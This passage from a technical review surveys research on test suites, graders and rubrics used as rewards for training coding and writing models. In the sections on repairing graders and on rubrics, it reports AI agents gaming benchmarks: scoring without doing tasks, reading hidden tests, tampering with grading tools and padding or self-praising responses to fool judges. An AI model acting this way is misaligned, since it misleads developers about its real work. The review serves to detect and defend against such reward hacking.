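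The policy also solved more of the 270 issues it had not trained on. Several control runs show where the improvement came from. Precision here is the share of patches accepted by the policy's tests that were actually correct.

| Reinforcement learning | Issues solved on first attempt | Precision of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
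| Plus a reward for the test as a whole | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Plus credit for each assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Credit spread evenly over the assertions | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| Credit shuffled among the assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |

More than half of the 7.8-point gain came from ordinary rewards for correct patches. The rewards for good tests added 3.4 points, or about nine issues. Shuffling the credit among assertions removed most of that 3.4-point gain, so the gain depends largely on which assertions receive credit.

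In all of these runs, the benchmark's hidden tests determined which patches were correct, so the runs don't compare a weak reward suite with a strong one. The policy's own tests helped in other ways, such as choosing among several patches. When the researchers kept the original model's patches and replaced only its tests with the trained model's, the share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

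The source of the wrong patches affected the results. The trained policy solved 40.4% of issues when all the mutants were rule-made and 43.0% when a strong language model also wrote some. With a weaker model's mutants, it solved 41.1%. Realistic mistakes therefore seem more useful for training than mechanical ones, unless the second source helped mainly by adding more mutants.

Even so, the tests worked best on faults like those in training. They rejected 91% of mutants made by rules used in training, 84% of those made by new rules and 79% of those from a language model not used in training. They rejected 74% of wrong repairs by independent systems, 12 points more than before reinforcement learning. But a developer who measured only the first group of mutants would expect 9% of wrong repairs to pass, when 26% did.

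The assertion credit does not penalize rejecting a right answer. When Mohsin and colleagues added such a penalty, acceptance of correct alternative repairs rose from 78% to 84%, and the share of issues solved stayed about the same. The penalty is the training counterpart of running a verifier on correct answers that look different from the reference.

### Training a coder and a tester against each other

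Candidate programs go out of date as the policy improves. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training two models together, a coder and a tester. The coder writes programs and earns a reward when they pass tests. The tester reads each program, writes tests for it, and earns a reward for valid tests that the program fails. A reference solution supplies the expected values, so the tester can't earn a reward by inventing wrong ones. The system also records tests that earlier programs failed and reruns them until the coder reliably passes them.

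In one example, a program had to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing the same set twice. It passed all the human-written tests and those of the untrained tester, including one on a list of four zeros. After training, the tester tried [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], where the program should report −2, 1 and 1 once. The program reported them twice, because after finding a match it moved inward from both ends and found the same three values again. Four zeros are too few to expose this fault, because the two ends meet before a second match.

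Wang and colleagues compared this system with training on human-written tests. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 56.95% with the trained tester and 56.23% with the human-written tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70.72% and 70.37%. These gains are small, but matching human-written tests without writing any is useful.

A second experiment is more directly relevant to failure-first design. The researchers gave the tester only the problem description, without the program. It still wrote five tests per response, but the coder's average accuracy fell to 55.00%. Most of the drop came from HumanEval+, where accuracy fell by four points. Showing the tester the actual wrong program therefore seems to raise the coder's average accuracy by about two points when the number of tests is roughly fixed.

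There are two reasons for caution. The system discards invalid and repeated tests and adds old ones that programs have failed, so the coder did not face exactly the same number of tests in each version. In another version, a single model wrote both the programs and the tests, again without showing the tester the program. It scored 55.88%, almost a point higher, so about half the apparent benefit could depend on other details of the setup.

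Wang and colleagues also trained new coders, each with a fixed set of tests from a different tester. The coder's accuracy was 55.40% with the untrained tester's tests and 56.75% with the trained tester's. Training makes a tester's tests valid more often as well as better at catching errors, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of targeting errors.

Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, need no expected outputs for their test inputs because they look only for inputs that make a program crash or run forever. They keep an input if it makes some candidate programs fail in this way but not others. After five rounds of training on the programs that did best, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of contest problems rose from 41.7% to 46.7%. But Huang, Yu and Wei chose those programs partly by ordinary tests with known answers, and some of the gain probably came from practising on correct programs. The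 method also can't catch a program that finishes normally but returns the wrong answer.

A reward curve shows how well a policy satisfies its own verifier, which may differ from what the coder has learned. Zhu and Kang, for example, got higher rewards from an answer key full of mistakes. *ATGen* (2025) nevertheless presents rising reward curves as proof that its test writer is a better source of rewards than others. *CodeContests+* (2025) has a better design because it scores its trained policies on LiveCodeBench, and it reports a benefit from better tests.

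### Fewer tests, better choices

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a test suite's strength doesn't depend only on its size. It trains a model to write tests one at a time and rewards each test only for killing mutants that all earlier tests missed. A test that kills no new mutants earns a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer.

The experiment started with CodeRM-8B, a model already trained to write tests. When it wrote 20 tests per problem, the first five killed more than 85% of the mutants that the whole suite killed. After further training with the new reward, the model wrote fewer but more effective tests.

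| Test writer | Tests per problem | Mutants killed | Right program chosen from 10 | Right program chosen from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 7.6 | 45.5% | 45.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1 | 58.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| MIST-RL | 6.1 | 74.0% | 48.8% | 62.8% |

The last two columns show how often each suite picked a correct program from a set of candidates for HumanEval+ problems. The advantage over CodeRM-8B is five of the 164 problems with ten candidates and two with twenty, which is too small to be strong evidence. Zhu and colleagues did not use the tests to train a coding model.

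The Qwen3-14B row also weakens the case for mutation scores. Its tests killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B's but were worse for choosing programs, especially from 20 candidates. Since these mutants come from fixed rules, they may have little in common with the mistakes in the candidate programs.

### More tests, harder problems or better targets?

The main comparisons differ in both the number of tests and where they came from.

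| Comparison | Tests in the weaker and stronger suites | Basis of the stronger tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, original or larger suite | 3 and 105 per task | Reference programs | 0.20 |
| Ruan and colleagues, round 0 or round 3 | 11 and 35 per problem | Candidate programs from eight models | 2.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, tester without or with sight of the program | 5 and 5 per response | The policy's current program | 1.95 |
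| Zhu and colleagues, choosing from ten programs | 7.6 and 6.1 per problem | Rule-made mutants | 3.05 |

The gains come from different benchmarks, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Zhang's larger suite, in the first row, wasn't built from the policy's failures, so its result doesn't show that failure-first design failed. Still, the experiment suggests that a suite built from a failure list could not have helped that small model much more on those tasks, if the larger suite caught most of the errors that the original tests missed.

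More tests alone can't explain all the gains. Zhang multiplied the number of tests by more than 30 and gained almost nothing, while Wang and colleagues gained about two points without asking for more tests. The number of tests may still matter, because extra tests could help more when the original suite is weaker or the problems are more complex.

Increased difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for the EvolveCoder results. Suppose 95% of a policy's programs pass the tests for a problem, and GRPO samples them in groups of eight. All eight programs then pass in 66% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. If stricter tests lower the pass rate to 70%, all eight pass in only 6% of groups. The stricter tests would improve training, but the developer might gain as much by keeping the old tests and choosing harder problems.

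Filtering can have a similar effect. Dropping problems that nearly every program solves removes wasted groups, and dropping tests that almost no program passes removes some false negatives. A developer could do both with tests written entirely from the specification.

Zhang and colleagues, who build tests from faulty programs, tried to make a fairer comparison by recreating two other methods on the same contest problems and choosing the number of tests per problem accordingly. One was HardTests, in which a language model writes programs that generate difficult inputs and a known solution supplies the answers. But they gave their own method a denser reward than the others, and they credit part of its improvement to that reward. The comparison therefore can't show how much the faulty programs contributed.

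None of these studies compares policies trained with the two test designs while keeping the number of tests, the problems and the reward rule the same. The tester experiment in *Code-A1* comes closest.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner experiment would start with a large pool of tests for each problem. Researchers would run every test on several different correct programs and discard any that reject one, so that all the suites have similar false negative rates. They would then draw suites of equal size from the pool in four ways:

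- at random
- to reject as many rule-made mutants as possible
- to reject wrong programs from other models
- to reject the policy's own wrong programs, starting with the most frequent errors

The policy being trained, the problems and the reward rule would be the same for every test suite. Repeating the runs with, say, five and 35 tests per problem would show how much the number of tests matters and whether targeting errors matters more when tests are scarce. Another set of runs would use randomly chosen tests on harder problems, selected to match the fourth group's pass rate. If those runs did equally well, the fourth group's benefit would come from difficulty.

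A shared pool leaves out tests that someone would think to write only after seeing a particular wrong program, and such tests may be the main advantage of a failure list. A second version should therefore have the test writer work both with and without the wrong programs, and keep the same number of valid tests from each condition. In both versions, the final scores should come from tests that an independent team wrote by another method, because a suite drawn from the same pool would favour whichever policy had trained on similar tests.

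A first experiment using Zhang's materials would take little new work. For each of the 250 tasks, a researcher could pick the three tests from the larger suite that reject the most wrong programs in the 16-sample audit, then compare training on those tests with training on three picked at random. The difference would probably be small, because about two thirds of the tasks that could be scored in the audit showed no leak. Tasks with weaker original tests would give a more informative result.

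The experiment would need more runs than most of these studies used. Zhang used five pairs of runs and could not reliably detect differences below 1.5 points. A rough calculation from the spread of those results suggests that a researcher would need 10 to 20 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point.

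## Trials of repairing graders from known failures

When an audit finds wrong outputs that a grader accepts, developers can patch the grader to reject them. Retesting the grader on those outputs shows only whether it now rejects the known failures. A fair trial also needs a new search for wrong outputs that pass, and a check that honest solutions still pass. In trials from 2026, mostly on benchmarks for AI agents, patches usually blocked some new failures, but many fewer than retesting on the known ones would suggest.

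### Replaying an exploit and searching again

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested patches to ten benchmarks against both the original exploits and a new search for exploits. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing any of the tasks, and it reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. A second agent then patched each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

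Patches held only on benchmarks with better basic designs, such as strong isolation between the agent and the grader. Where the two share an environment, an agent can interfere with grading in so many ways that blocking one makes little difference. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of search and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and on two of them to zero, though zero means only that the same attacker found no more exploits. The loop also did not check whether honest solutions still passed, so stricter grading of all solutions could explain part of the drop.

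Replaying a known exploit against a repaired task can miss other routes to the same material. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, repaired a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent could look up protected material. The patch blocked the route the agent had used, and the replayed exploit failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the task's files, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the researchers removed the copy, no further attempt reached the material, and one solved the task honestly. They tried this process on only three tasks, and they stress that "closed" means closed to the models and number of attempts they used.

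### A loop of attack, repair and honest solution

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) began with an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Three leading models, told to look for shortcuts but not shown the graders, found exploits for 323 of the tasks (16%). That share is uncertain because a follow-up by several of the same researchers reports the same 3,632 successful attacks but counts 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 (22%).

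To repair the graders, they built a loop with three roles, each played by a language model:

1. An attacker tries up to three times to pass the grader without doing the task.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and patches the grader.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop then repeats on the patched grader for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the attacker fails three times in a row. In most rounds the attacker can read the grader's code, which the attackers in the final test can't do. Fixers working on similar tasks also share their patches.

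Zhong and colleagues' trial on KernelBench, a benchmark of fast programs for graphics processors, showed the importance of the third role, the solver. They used the reference solution in its place, and tested the result on one task because all the tasks they repaired share a grader. Before the repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro got past the grader in 62% of attempts when given exploits that other teams had documented. After the repair it never did, but the grader also rejected every honest solution, whereas it had previously accepted 98% of Gemini's. The patches had disabled a standard programming interface that the task instructions demonstrate but the reference solution doesn't use. The researchers then showed the fixer one rejected honest solution. The resulting edit brought acceptance back to 98%, and the attacks still failed.

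The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash for all three roles on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of terminal tasks. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro again carried out the final test.

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Documented exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Fresh attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The repair worked less well against the eight publicly documented exploits than against the fresh attacks. Neither kind was on the failure list, and Zhong and colleagues had kept the public exploits out of the loop for the final test. People had devised all eight of these exploits, while the fresh attacks came from a close relative of the model that had compiled the list, and so probably resembled the listed failures more. The repair therefore helped against both kinds of unlisted attack, but more against those similar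 to the listed failures.

Some graders can't be repaired this way. One task asks the agent to erase a file by overwriting it several times, but no check run inside the task's environment could distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

### Weaker models against a stronger attacker

The follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reported much better results. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, ran the repair loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the repaired tasks. The success rate of fresh attacks fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, while the pass rate of honest attempts fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and tasks, and the second counted an attack only if a judge confirmed it.

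Zeng and colleagues also changed the method. Most importantly, before the loop began, they moved the grader into a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that receives only the agent's output files named on a list. The fixer could now edit both the grader and that list. The attacker could read the grader's code in every round, and the maximum number of rounds rose to 15.

Each patch also had to pass three checks. A reviewer rejected patches that weakened the grader or changed the task, every known honest solution had to pass again, and a solver had to complete the task from scratch without help. On one task, all 11 known solutions passed after the patch, but the patch had left out a file that a new solution needed. Only the solver's new attempt revealed this.

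The researchers ran versions of the method with parts removed. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded against each version.

| Version | Honest attempts | Fresh attacks | Documented exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
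| Sandbox, one repair from a fixed list | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Sandbox and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Sandbox and loop, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The separate sandbox, which required no failure list, reduced new attacks slightly more than the whole loop did without it. Against documented exploits, the sandbox accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Many of those exploits interfere with the tools a grader depends on, and isolation blocks them as a group. It therefore makes sense to isolate the grader before compiling a list of ways to get around it.

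The fourth row is closest to an ordinary failure list. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on the sandboxed grader and then repaired it once. This cut fresh attacks by about six points, compared with 18 for the loop. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the loop allowed many repairs and the fixed list only one. But a list compiled before a repair also can't contain the faults that the repair introduces. In one task, both methods added new tests that relied on a helper function, which submitted code could alter. A later attack in the loop exposed this weakness and the fixer removed it, while the single repair left it in place.

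A weak attacker can prepare a grader for a strong attacker largely because the weak one can read the grader's code. Without that access, the loop cut fresh attacks only from 30.1% to 25.8%. With access, the rate fell to 18.3% after two rounds and 13.1% after five, so most of the improvement came early.

A model that could read the repaired grader still succeeded in 63.1% of its attacks. This matters if the grader's code is public or the policy can infer it from many rewards. The repairs were also less effective on SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, where they reduced the success rate of fresh attacks by Opus 5 from 90.1% to 35.1%. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired graders, so we don't know how well the repairs would work in reinforcement learning.

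### Running each new test on both programs

These loops confirm a repair by running it. Rajan instead tried letting a language model judge the repairs, on eight of the SWE-bench Verified tasks where the audit had found a wrong patch that passed. One model wrote tests to reject the wrong patches, and a judge read the tests and assessed whether they would work. The judge rated seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was.

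Many of the tests were broken. In a second run, Rajan tried each new test on the correct patch before showing it to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined a few such failures from the first run and found causes including a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour.

The median example shows why a test has to be run on both a correct and an incorrect program. Suppose the test is meant to catch a program that returns the mean instead of the median.

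| New test | Correct program | Program that returns the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of [1, 2, 9] is 2 | passes | fails | blocks the error |
| Median of [1, 2, 3] is 2 | passes | passes | changes nothing |
| Median of [1, 2, 9] is 3 | fails | fails | rejects both |
| Median of [1, 2, 9] is 4 | fails | passes | rejects only the right program |

A good test rejects the wrong program and accepts the right one. A developer who runs the tests only on the wrong program can't tell a good test from one that rejects both programs, and running them only on the right program doesn't reveal which tests accept both. Rajan's results include both mistakes. Across four runs of the trial, running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch. Of these, 31 were true. In 14 the test failed on the correct patch, and in 16 it passed on both patches.

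The wrong program used as a target must also be the one that got past the grader. Rajan later discovered that three of the four runs took their targets from a file that another experiment had overwritten, so 19 of their 20 target patches were not the ones the audit had verified, and the software raised no error. An early version of the study reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, but that figure, which still appears in Gupta and Joshi's survey, was based on the judge's verdicts.

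With both checks in place, repair became much more dependable. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, Rajan's system produced a test that the wrong patch failed and the correct one passed. This proves only that those patches now fail. Results on DeepSWE give some evidence of a wider effect. Rajan wrote tests to reject 12 wrong patches on eight tasks, then ran the tests on all 437 passing patches that models had submitted for those tasks. The tests rejected the 12 and another 19. Nobody has reviewed the 19, so they could be further wrong patches or correct ones that the new tests wrongly reject.

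### SWE-bench Pro after 404 hours of repair

People can repair graders too, but what they fix depends on the failures they start from. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults in SWE-bench Pro. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642 in the benchmark.

Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them. A wrong patch passed on 23 tasks. On another 35, a patch passed that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong. Models gave all the final verdicts.

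This result doesn't show that a failure list is useless, because the engineers were mostly fixing graders that rejected right answers. Of the 391 tasks they repaired and kept, 228 had faults in the grading set-up, and 119 had tests that required something the instructions didn't mention. To check an edited instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. That solution had to pass the hidden tests, which is a strong safeguard against rejecting right answers.

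The protection against accepting wrong patches was much weaker. The engineers did not write new tests. They discarded 33 tasks whose tests they judged insufficient and repaired only one other, by adding a single assertion. They did block several ways of cheating, for example by cutting off access to websites where agents could find the original fix and by grading each patch in a clean environment. But the final check on all 642 tasks was that the reference patch passed and an empty patch failed. The empty patch was the only wrong answer they tried on every task, and almost any test suite would reject it.

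For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan wrote a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. The engineers could have found many of these faults by running a few plausible wrong patches on each task, at a small fraction of the review's cost. There is no matching attack on the original benchmark, so it's impossible to tell whether the repairs had already lowered the rate.

### Three costs of repair

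The first drawback is new false negatives. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench trial, the repair lowered the success rate of attacks by 22.5 percentage points, but it also lowered the pass rate of honest attempts by 10.9 points. One patch blocked a false claim of success by checking a program's intermediate calculations, which made it also reject valid solutions that used a slightly different method. Assuming every lost pass was a correct solution, the repair reduced the total number of wrong verdicts only if attacks made up more than about a third of attempts. For Zeng and colleagues' trial, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 3%.

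The true thresholds may be lower, because some honest attempts that the original graders accepted were probably wrong. In training, accepting a wrong answer can also do more harm than rejecting a right one. Still, a developer whose model rarely cheats could easily make a grader less accurate by hardening it without careful validation.

The second drawback is that a repair may fit the list of known failures too closely. The clearest case is a version of the KernelBench trial in which the attacker, a Gemini model, couldn't read the grader and the fixers didn't share patches. After two rounds, the attacker found nothing more. The success rate of fresh attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 20%, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 61%. The repair therefore helped against one model family but not another, although this was a single task with 49 attacks per model. Language-model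 judges have the same weakness. In the judge repair that Gupta and Joshi describe, training on known failures prevented collapse, but a renewed search still found other failures. Developers can reduce this risk by using several model families to build the list and keeping another one for the final test.

The third drawback is upkeep, because both models and software change. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 had exploited a fault on 24% of the tasks they compared, and the later Fable 5 on 73%. The next version, Fable 5.1, did so on 11% of a slightly different set. The models did not all run under the same conditions, which may explain some of the differences. Even so, a list based on Opus 4.7 would have given little warning of what Fable 5 did.

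*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the faults that accumulate in a benchmark "benchmark maintenance debt". The designers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reviewed its tasks and tested them for exploits before release, but 28 of the 89 needed repair within months. In 43% of those 28, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. A grader can therefore go wrong even if the policy stays the same. Rerunning the reference solution at intervals takes little effort and can catch many of these faults.

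Rerunning the reference solution won't reveal wrong answers that pass, and users have little reason to complain about them. Rajan found four wrong agent solutions that Terminal-Bench 2's graders had accepted. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, fixed none of the grader faults that let them through.

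## Rubrics and critics for tasks without a reference answer

Many requests, such as a question about symptoms or a request for a short biography, have no single right answer. A common way to score the responses is a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A language-model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

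R = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

A rubric that gives most of its points for avoiding faults can reward an empty answer. Suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky and three for avoiding irrelevant detail. A correct, concise answer scores 100%, a correct but padded one 75%, and an empty one 25%, because it contains no irrelevant detail. If the weights were swapped, the empty answer would score 75% and the padded one 25%.

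Even for these tasks, developers often write a rubric by starting from one good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, which it labels essential, important, optional or pitfall. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with a good answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without one. A developer who has no good answer can write criteria from the request alone, or can start from what models write in response.

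### A critic that looks for the weakest claim

If an answer must meet every requirement, one failure is enough to reject it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use this to avoid writing a list at all. They train one model to write and another, the critic, to find the writer's most likely mistake. For biographies, the method works like this:

1. The writer produces ten biographies of the same person.
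2. The critic reads each biography and names a claim that is probably false, along with its sentence number. It makes four such proposals per biography.
3. An outside program confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, so the critic can't win by inventing an error. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns a reward and the writer doesn't. If the claim is true, the writer earns the reward.
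5. Training makes the writer favour biographies that survived the checks, and the critic favour proposals that exposed an error.

The critic in effect supplies a failure list a few entries at a time, and because it trains alongside the writer, the entries change as the writer's mistakes change. Wu and colleagues compared this method with checking every claim and with using a learned reward model that checks none. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people it had not trained on.

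| Training method | True claims | False claims | Share true | Claims checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | 0 |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic matched or slightly beat full checking with less than a fifth of the checks. In three repeat runs with a smaller model, it averaged 83.1%, against 79.3% for full checking. It saves more checks on longer biographies, since an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims and a four-sentence one about 17. However, the count of checks excludes the compute used to train and run the critic. The same fact-checking tool supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so these results wouldn't reveal its mistakes.

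A writer trained against a frozen critic that looks for false claims can learn to avoid it partly by saying less. For Qwen3-4B, the share of true claims was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with a trained one, 82.5% against 81.7%. But the number of true claims fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic, whereas it rose to 21.6 with the trained one. Even a trained critic of this kind can't flag a missing fact, however important, because it has to name a claim in the text.

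The method also depends on the outside check. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims ended at 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Wikipedia can settle where someone was born, but there is no comparable source for whether an argument is persuasive or advice is wise. In a second trial, on code, the critic proposed test inputs and a program written by another model supplied the expected outputs. Training with the critic gave an average score of 53.2 on coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for ordinary test rewards, and used about a tenth as many problems. Because that trial had a reference program, it provides little evidence about tasks without one.

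### Learning only from rejections

RLAC rewards the writer when a critic finds no false claim, even though the answer may still contain one. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) give no reward in that case. They call a check "one-sided" if its rejections are reliable but its acceptances show only that it found no fault. Before training, they measured four such checks, among others, on outputs from Qwen3-4B.

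| Task | Check | Accepted outputs that were wrong | Rejected outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programs) | Public tests | 64.5% | 100% | 87.9% |
| CodeContests (programs) | Public tests | 20.7% | 100% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and rule checks | 73.0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors | 46.3% | 95.8% | 12.5% |

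The 100% figures follow from the definition, since a program that fails a necessary condition must be wrong. They hold only if the condition is necessary, and the audits of SWE-bench showed that tests written for one particular fix often check conditions that a correct program need not meet.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) samples 16 outputs per problem and lowers the probability of those the check rejects. It never directly raises the probability of an accepted output. The loss for a rejected output y is

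L(y) = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y)/π₀(y))^β)

where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, π₀(y) is the probability under a reference copy of the model, and β sets how sharply the penalty fades. The downward push has strength 1 when the two probabilities are equal and approaches zero as y becomes much rarer than in the reference copy. This keeps the policy from spending effort on mistakes it has almost stopped making.

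NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of the 16 outputs that passed. If four passed, the loss counts a quarter as much. If none did, NOPO skips the problem, because nothing suggests the policy can do better on it and the probability taken from one mistake might move to another.

An undetected wrong answer can still gain probability from this. In the earlier exponential-weights example, lowering the probability of every rejected output has the same effect as raising that of every accepted one, since the probabilities must sum to one. A real training run differs because it samples only a few outputs. Raising the accepted ones takes probability away from right answers that weren't sampled, while lowering the rejected ones frees probability for them. That probably explains why NOPO helps most when a model gets many attempts, as in these results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests.

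| Attempts per problem | No training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

A problem counts as solved here if any attempt is right. With one attempt, GRPO did far better than NOPO despite rewarding false positives, and NOPO scored slightly below the untrained model on LiveCodeBench. Xu and colleagues reasonably present the results at high attempt counts as evidence that the policy can solve new problems. But most users want one good answer, and a developer who samples 16 programs still has to find the right one, which a one-sided check can't reliably identify.

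NOPO had the weakest signal to learn from on OlympiadBench, where Qwen3-8B caught only 8.8% of its own wrong answers. It scored 76.5% there at 16 attempts, slightly below GRPO's 77.0%. The researchers could score every task against a known right answer, so the method remains untested on open-ended writing. An essay critic would probably be more like the OlympiadBench check than a test suite.

### Criteria drawn from sampled answers

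Policies develop faults during training that no rubric writer expected. One is self-praise, where a response claims that its advice is the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. For each prompt, the method pairs responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. Eight pairs yield about eight criteria, which supplement the ones people wrote in advance.

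They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a judge compares a model's responses to general requests with another model's responses.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Written in advance by a model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
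| Written in advance by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Same, plus criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses did better than criteria drawn from single responses on every measure here, so comparing responses seems to help. But much of the apparent improvement came from longer responses. After adjusting for length, the 25-point gain over the untrained model shrinks to about two points, and rubrics written by people produce no gain.

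Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. This is a reason to add criteria, but it is only an upper limit, and the proof assumes that every listed criterion is correct and correctly weighted.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares strong responses, most of which the policy couldn't yet write, and draws criteria from their differences. GPT-4.1 identifies what separates the two responses that score highest under the current rubric, then revises the rubric to reflect that difference. In one medical case, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response should call for urgent imaging.

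Qwen3-8B-Base scored 30.0 on HealthBench when trained with a rubric written from the prompt alone. Revising the rubric with one pair of responses from a weaker model lowered the score to 29.1, while using one pair from a stronger model raised it to 31.6. Using four varied pairs of strong responses raised it to 35.1, though some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of revision. The weaker pairs more often led to penalties and corrections of plain errors, while the stronger pairs led to finer distinctions. These results are evidence against building a rubric from obvious failures alone.

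A mathematical model in the same study explains why. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of a response with score u by e^(u/β). If true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, ranking the best tenth of responses in reverse order lowers quality e⁹, or about 8,100, times as much as doing the same to the worst tenth. But the exponential depends on the rubric's score, not on true quality, so a terrible response that the rubric scores near the top is as harmful as the formula implies, while one that scores near zero hardly matters.

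Even the revised rubrics were poor at distinguishing between strong responses. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 48% of pairs, up from 40% for the original rubrics, with ties counted as errors. GPT-4.1 had also written the rubrics, which should have made agreement easier. Rubric writers have continued to work from sample responses. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the prompt for the first draft of a rubric already includes a set of responses, with an instruction to write yes-or-no criteria specific to the request.

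### A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric by writing responses that the judge wrongly credits, or by satisfying every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then reviewed the judges' verdicts.

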